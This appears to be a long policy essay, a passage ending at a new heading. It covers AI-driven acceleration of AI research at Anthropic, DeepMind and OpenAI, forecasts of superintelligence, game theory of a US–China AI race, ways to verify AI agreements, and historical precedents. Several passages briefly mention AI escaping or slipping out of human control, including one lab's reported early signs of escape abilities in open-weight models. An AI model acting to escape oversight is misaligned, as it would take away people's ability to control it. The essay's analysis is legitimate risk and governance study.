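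METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute more quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

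AI still mostly assists with AI research rather than leading it. In September, Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

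Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, the best current methods are not yet common knowledge, and competitors cannot simply learn them from a model they have copied. Keeping methods secret is a weak restraint, but it slows the spread of one important input.

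Benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration, because they favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. The pace of progress can also double without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, again driven by reasoning models. A good new idea can speed up progress for a while, whether it comes from a person or an AI. METR itself thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

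Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, with some saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. Even if the employees were right, the company was improving its models only about twice as fast. A shortage of chips would explain the difference, since a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the experiment to run, but so would employees overestimating their own speed.

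### Google and OpenAI

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). DeepMind interviewed 12 senior staff and tracked an index based on 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of changes. The share handed over entirely to AI agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

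DeepMind's index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 points before. The difference was not statistically significant, so DeepMind was justified in reporting no clear acceleration. But the new rate was about 30% higher, and 30% is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies' results are therefore easier to reconcile than they appear from the headlines. DeepMind may have accelerated by too little to detect in half a year, or not at all.

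The company's most capable model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that Google's recent gains came instead from advances in recursive self-improvement. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* notes that investors were worried about the return on Google's AI spending, which gave him a reason to sound confident. He may also have known about newer results, since Google had released other models after Argon, but without figures for those models, the October report is better evidence.

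OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, estimates that the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggled with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

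Tests outside the companies have produced more impressive results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that public models could complete tasks that take people up to about 27 hours half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks all had checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

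Even a factor of 2.3 would explain only part of the difference between 27 hours in METR's tests and two to four hours inside OpenAI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than any benchmark, and that the gap between forecasts and internal data is growing. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In October its agents did better at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March at tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle equally well had more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. At either rate, AI is quickly getting better at the work of building AI.

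Judgement seems to be improving more slowly. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Companies can easily reward a model for a program that works, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. This is probably the biggest remaining obstacle to AI that improves itself without people.

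### From faster research to an explosion

The AI Futures Project takes METR's findings about Anthropic as a sign that full automation is close. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress at the company by a factor of about 1.7. They attribute 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, and 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They point out that employees would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to produce this speedup, because progress also depends on chips and data.

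They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. One of their methods extends the recent trend in how well models choose research directions, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends employees' reports of their own productivity, and gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, half reached the milestone by February 2027.

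That last result deserves less trust than the simpler ones. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of the model, progress this fast by November had less than a 4% chance. Its creators could not decide what had gone wrong. Runs selected because they happened to be right about November may still be wrong about February.

The project's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that at the end of 2025 the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. Eleven months later, the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Updating on evidence is sensible, but swings this large suggest that nobody should plan around a particular year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who worries at least as much about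 the danger, puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than even.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a company's AI would do all the research, but it would still need the company's chips and electricity that somebody pays for. The company or a government could switch it off, at least while the AI remained under control. Automated research is already expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Someone with a stolen copy of the AI would have to find the chips to run it before it did them much good.

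Recursive self-improvement would therefore bring superintelligence sooner but would not make it unavoidable. People might have only months to stop it, in which case a treaty that took four years to negotiate would come too late. Methods might also improve much faster than sixfold a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

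Step (3) is already true only if somebody could build a superintelligence from copied models and too few chips for a government to find. The strongest evidence for this would be an open-weight model that discovered important new methods on a few hundred chips. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when METR checked it. Newer models would probably do better, and if they began to beat the speedrun's volunteers by a wide margin at the same cost, that would be a bad sign for restraint.

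The barn argument would also be stronger if developers with few chips kept up with the frontier while the leaders kept their methods and outputs secret. Sixfold yearly progress would be alarming if it continued among researchers who had no large clusters for experiments. Restraint would look more practical if METR or others found that a shortage of chips for experiments slowed research sharply, even with excellent AI assistants. It would also look more practical if models remained bad at choosing what to study, because governments would then still be dealing with a limited number of human experts.

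Companies could settle some of this fairly cheaply. Anthropic or OpenAI could give a research team its best AI but only a small number of chips, and measure how much the team's progress slowed. If it hardly slowed, a limit on chips would delay more powerful AI much less than supporters of the limit hope.

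## Can rivals hold back together?

Governments that could stop superintelligence by controlling chips might still choose not to. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

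Bessent's prediction about China may be wrong, and even if it is right, the United States might still do better to pause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when his conclusion about the United States follows from his prediction.

### Two games

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and measure how much a country values each result. Each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that holds back alone gets 0. The outcome depends on how much a country gets by racing alone.

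| A country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always better. A country that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. This is called the prisoner's dilemma. In it, the United States should race even if it is certain that China will pause, so Bessent's prediction about China doesn't affect the choice.

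If racing alone is worth 3, the game is a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit. A country should hold back if it is sure its rival will, because 4 is more than 3, and race if it is sure its rival will race. If it is unsure, let *p* be the probability that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than two-thirds, so in this game Bessent's conclusion does depend on his prediction.

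In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks the AI race loosely resembles the prisoner's dilemma and that the United States and China would be better off playing Stag Hunt. The two countries can't switch just by deciding to, but they can change the payoffs.

Verification, meaning ways for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it, is the most obvious method. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a country that races while its rival holds back, and the penalty is worth 4. Racing alone then pays 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. With the same penalty, other chances of detection give these results:

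| Chance of detection | Average payoff for racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | Racing is always better |
| 25% | 4 | Racing is better unless the rival is certain to hold back |
| 50% | 3 | More than 67% |
| 75% | 2 | More than 50% |
| 100% | 1 | More than 40% |

Inspectors do not need to catch every cheat, but even perfect inspection would not remove the need for trust. A country that expects its rival to race will still race, because nobody is left to impose the penalty once both have broken the agreement. Companies within one country are in a better position because their government can penalise all of them. If the average penalty of 2 also applied when both companies raced, a company would never do better by racing than by holding back. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a good reason to ask governments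 to restrain their competitors as well.

Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. If a country has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds the country needs. This is an argument for starting with the United States and China, which could then pressure everyone else.

Kluth also points out that players can reach a stable result in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each country will stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. A country that cheats then gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is the better choice as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. A series of short pauses might work like this. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained permanent power over the others,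 they would have no later round in which to punish it. For a similar reason, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that a country would accept monitoring if it expected its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage.

### When winning is dangerous

The payoff of 5 assumes that the winner can control what it builds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and probably then to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scher is the lead author of the draft treaty. (This is a different Barnett from the one at Mechanize.) They rate the risk of losing control as high if the US government races for global dominance, and low if countries agree to halt. These ratings are their own judgement, but anyone who shares it should doubt that racing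 alone is worth 5.

Suppose that winning is worth 5 to a country that keeps control and 0 to one that loses it. With a 40% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 3, so the game is a stag hunt even without inspectors. With any risk below 20%, it is still a prisoner's dilemma. But losing control of a superintelligence could be much worse than losing a race. If it is worth −10, a risk of about 7% brings the value of racing alone below 4. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That isn't quite the same as the risk that a winning country loses control, but if the two were about equal, a 10% risk would make the game a stag hunt if losing control is worth −10, but not if it is worth 0.

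A catastrophe of this kind would also kill people in countries that had held back. In the extreme case, any superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. A country would then gain nothing by joining the race, even if its rival was certain to continue, but it would have an overwhelming reason to stop that rival, perhaps by force. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This approach needs little cooperation, but it works only while countries can see and reach one another's projects, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

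Kluth thinks the game of chicken describes the race better than the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst result comes if neither swerves. Suppose each country gets −2 if both race, while a country that holds back alone gets 0. A country that is certain its rival will race should then hold back, so "the Chinese won't pause" would become an argument for an American pause.

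Chicken is a good model if the danger comes mainly from haste, because a developer with no close rival would have time to be careful, but it is a poor model if a single superintelligence is as deadly as two. Each driver in the game wants the other to believe that he will never swerve, so a government that publicly refuses to pause might privately be willing to.

A government that considers the danger from advanced AI small will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is in a stag hunt. At the summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to go faster before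 they can "also feel the risks".

Evidence about the danger can therefore make cooperation easier, especially if each country's own researchers produce it. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. It would find it harder to make those charges against a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University. The laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could let AI escape human control, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

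Fear of the rival, by contrast, raises the confidence needed to hold back. If Bessent is right that a Chinese victory would leave Americans with no future, the payoff for holding back alone should be far below 0. If it is −10, a player in the stag hunt needs a 92% chance that the rival will hold back, up from 67%. So a person who dreads both an uncontrolled AI and a Chinese victory could consistently want a joint pause but refuse to sign one without extremely reliable inspections.

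### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into several tasks, including finding out where the chips are, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are authentic. Satellites, sales records and factory inspections help with finding the chips, but they are much less useful for learning what is happening inside a data centre that a government has declared.

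Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly controlled technical body would compare the records with lists of chips, and inspectors could ask to visit a site if something did not match. Chips might also use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing a company's training method.

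This agreement would not limit what either country could build, but its warnings can make restraint less risky. A country that learns early that its rival is racing can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. If that raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, restraint makes sense in the stag hunt with only a 50% chance that the rival will also hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be better, so warnings would have to come with penalties.

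Inspections can also expose secrets. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a country about its rival can also reveal the rival's weaknesses. Records detailed enough to prove that a training run is permitted might show competitors how to copy it, while vaguer records would make cheating easier to hide. Better AI would not necessarily solve this, because a program good at finding violations in the records would also be good at finding trade secrets. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when they disagreed over how many inspections to allow under a nuclear test ban.

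Reinforcement learning, a modern training method, adds a further complication. Developers use much of the computation to have a model attempt tasks, and from outside a data centre this may look much like a model answering customers' questions. Electricity use alone would probably not be enough to tell the two apart.

Faster research would also make cheating harder to catch. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would then have about a 47% chance of finding one that takes six months, but only a 19% chance of finding one that takes two. With a penalty of 4, the payoff from racing alone is about 3.1 if the project takes six months and 4.2 if it takes two. The shorter project puts the countries back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the inspectors are as good as before. This is a strong reason to negotiate before AI research speeds up much further.

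A large enough penalty is also hard to find. The United States could threaten to cut off China's supply of chips, but it has already withheld the best ones. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced NVIDIA chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, a second-tier model, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. China would lose little if denied chips it barely buys. Washington could instead offer better chips as a reward for compliance, but China could also use those chips to cheat.

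### What the two governments have agreed

In official statements, the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes intelligence sound fake. A dialogue it announces on super intelligence is therefore a dialogue on AI in general.

Earlier talks between the US and China went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls their May 2024 meeting in Geneva a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, says the Americans wanted to discuss safety and the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes his prediction that Beijing "will not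 negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He believes China's main aim is to catch up.

The two governments tried again in 2026. When Trump visited China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms. Before they met again in Washington in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

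The September summit produced a plan for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) include both. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

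On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow down. After the Shenzhen summit later that month, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

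None of these agreements imposes a penalty for racing, so they don't change the largest payoff in the game. They might give a country slightly earlier warning of trouble. The two governments have also started meeting regularly, which they would have to do before negotiating anything stronger.

The talks also don't prove that China won't pause. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases since 2021, which found published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. But China's new AI safety framework, released in September, lists loss of human control among the risks. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page safety document for a new model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation. This is only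 modest evidence that China would accept a halt, since careful companies may still want to race, but it counts against the idea that nobody there worries about safety.

Nobody has properly tested Bessent's prediction. Trump ruled out limits before the September summit began, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". An American president could offer China a six-month halt to the largest training runs, with the halt starting only after inspectors were working in both countries. If China refused, the United States would have better evidence for Bessent's view without having halted any training.

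### How a forecast can come true

In a stag hunt, hearing that nobody will stop is a reason not to stop. Suppose American officials believe that China has an 80% chance of holding back. Holding back is worth 3.2 to them on average and racing 2.8, so they hold back. An adviser then persuades them that the chance is only 50%. Now holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. Chinese officials see this and race as well, and the adviser appears to have been right, even if the original 80% estimate was correct.

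Bessent's remark could have this effect in Beijing as well as in Washington. A Chinese official who hears the US Treasury Secretary say that America can't pause has good reason to lower their estimate of *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, the remark wouldn't do this harm, because each country would race whatever it believed about the other.

Reassuring words have less effect than discouraging ones. A country that plans to race still prefers its rival to hold back, since its payoff is then 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt and 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. So it has a reason to promise restraint even if it is insincere. Xi's calls for human control and the promises of company heads are more credible if they come with a sacrifice, such as letting inspectors in.

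The 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings show how a belief that AI is inevitable can spread among lawmakers. Leach listed the witnesses by employer and interest, then grouped excerpts from their testimony by theme. Three themes stood out: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies are defending American values by building it. The last two support each other, because if rival countries are bound to build AI anyway, limits at home seem both useless and unpatriotic.

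Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, predicted that there would be no pause because the AI gold rush lacked rules and law enforcers. That reasonably explains why companies would not pause voluntarily, but it is an odd reason for a senator to give, since his job includes writing rules. Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss a law to slow AI, even though he took the danger seriously and knew that experts had asked for a pause. Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the hearings.

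Leach's study gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme appears, so a reader can't tell how dominant inevitability was. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the study lists 21 witnesses, which would put their share at just under half. The study also can't show that Blumenthal would have supported a pause if he had thought one possible. He did support some regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the most advanced models.

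It is easier to show that the industry's witnesses were inconsistent. Leach notes that they described AI as unstoppable and also warned that strict rules would hold it back. Both could be true if strict American rules moved development to other countries. But that is an objection to rules that bind only one country, and witnesses who believed it should have welcomed a treaty. William Dally of NVIDIA did ask for international rules.

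### Public opinion

Polls suggest that American voters would support a slowdown, though politicians may also assume otherwise. More people are generally worried than excited about AI, and more think it is developing too fast than too slowly. Many Americans also oppose new data centres. The Straits Times reports that in late August Trump warned that this backlash threatened the economy and might give China an advantage.

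People who say AI is developing too fast, or who object to a data centre nearby, do not necessarily want a pause, and they might change their minds if they thought China would take the lead. A poll with separate questions about an American pause and a joint pause with inspections would be more useful. Still, the existing answers make it hard to argue that American voters would be an obstacle to restraint.

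Opinion in other countries matters too, since a joint halt needs both sides to hold back. People in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous about AI, and people in Asia more excited. If the Chinese government wanted to pause, it might therefore get less encouragement from its public than the American government would, though it also depends less on winning elections.

### Useful beliefs and true ones

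Critics of the AI industry often point out that it profits from the belief that AI is inevitable. An essay in Prospect criticizes a story that makes technical progress "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature", and argues that the industry has used such stories to set the terms of debate. Companies do benefit when legislators think that limits are impossible. But a belief can benefit companies and still be true, as the belief that sunlight causes skin cancer benefits sunscreen manufacturers.

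People make the same kind of accusation against those who warn of extinction, saying that the warnings attract investment to AI companies and distract from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess this charge in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find that investment did rise, but see no evidence that the warnings caused it. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The same test can be applied to the claim about inevitability. A critic would have to show that belief in inevitability changed what legislators did, as well as that companies liked the result, and even then the belief might be true.

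A discouraging belief can also be true. If the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and nobody can verify an agreement, a government that persuades itself to be optimistic will hold back alone and get 0. The possibility that a forecast is self-fulfilling is a reason to ask what evidence supports it, but not a reason to believe the opposite. If Bessent knows of Chinese plans to race regardless of what the United States does, that is independent evidence. If he expects China to race only because China expects the United States to, each government is using the other's pessimism to justify its own, and reliable inspections could change both their minds.

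## What happened when other technologies were restrained?

Governments and scientists have often tried to limit technologies that already existed, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals, genetic engineering and encryption software. Their results ranged from almost complete success to almost complete failure. So it is not true in general that once people can do something, it is too late to stop them. The barn argument could still be right about AI if AI resembles the failures.

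### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). In 1975 there were between five and seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a single device. At the beginning of 2026 there were nine, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

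Kennedy had qualified his forecast with the words "unless we are successful". He gave it as a reason to keep negotiating, and that summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, but it only partly explains the low number of nuclear states. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes had not joined. Some governments decided against a bomb because an ally promised to defend them, and others because of the cost or opposition at home.

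More than thirty countries have considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most abandoned them. Sweden wanted a bomb in the 1950s and later changed course, as Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* recounts. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, the only country to have done so according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *South Africa*. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. All four countries disarmed within a decade of 1987, when Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, argued that nobody could "disinvent" nuclear weapons and that disarmament was a non-starter. Buzan was right that the knowledge would survive, but that didn't prevent these countries from disarming.

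The countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have cut them without giving them up. The world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, and the decline has nearly stopped. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

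New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) reports that American officials found no large-scale breach of the limits afterwards, although Russia may have slightly exceeded them during parts of 2024. The two arsenals are now uncapped for the first time since 1972, and both countries could nearly double their deployed forces by fully loading their missiles and bombers. Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there are still no negotiations, according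 to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Restraint therefore came too late to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but early enough to keep most countries from getting them. That might not be enough for superintelligence. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, an agreement that limited the number of builders to nine would have failed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent, because the United States proposed it while no other country had the bomb. It would have put all atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026). However, the plan had a handicap that a ban on superintelligence would not have, because it asked Soviet leaders to give up a weapon that their rival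 had already built and used.

### Biological weapons

The United States had a working arsenal of biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. For more than 20 years, it was the only treaty banning an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

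Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme a few months before they signed. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts its staff at between 25,000 and 32,000. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. At least seven reserve factories could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

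Why Moscow did this is still not entirely clear, because the documents remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests that Soviet biologists were behind the West and used military arguments to bring genetic engineering into the country. American intelligence had also been feeding Moscow a false story that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the story had made no difference.

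Western governments had some clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the full scale of the programme came out only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. After the first defection, British and American officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as 15 times in 14 months, without success. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed in 1992 and promised to abolish it. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

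This case is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence. The Soviet government signed a treaty and broke it on a vast scale, and nobody with detailed knowledge defected until more than 14 years after it took effect. The draft AI agreement relies partly on whistleblowers to find small hidden clusters of chips, and they might come forward much too late. But large data centres would be harder to hide than the Soviet programme, which could pass off much of its work as medicine or farming and faced no inspectors.

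The cheating also did less damage than it might have, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and so lost little by keeping its promise. A country that abstained from superintelligence while its rival cheated could lose a great deal. The treaty still had some value. The American and British programmes stayed closed, and no government today admits to having biological weapons.

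### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam for decades before anyone suspected they were harmful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

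Rich countries soon went further and stopped making CFCs for almost all purposes by 1996, and poorer countries did the same by 2010. Every country has joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls.

CFCs satisfied the first two steps of the barn argument. They existed, and nobody could remove the ones already in the air, some of which last for about a century. But governments could still stop companies from making more. They did, and the ozone layer began to recover, though scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

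Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. People used CFCs to keep food cold, and chemical companies could offer other gases that did the same. Some of these were not yet on the market when the treaty was signed in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said the year before that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created demand. So the treaty helped create the substitutes that made it affordable. Rich countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Some of the new gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

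Some factories broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Instruments thousands of kilometres away could detect the gas, so inspectors did not need to find the factories first. Training a forbidden AI model releases nothing comparable that could be detected from a distance.

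### Genetic engineering

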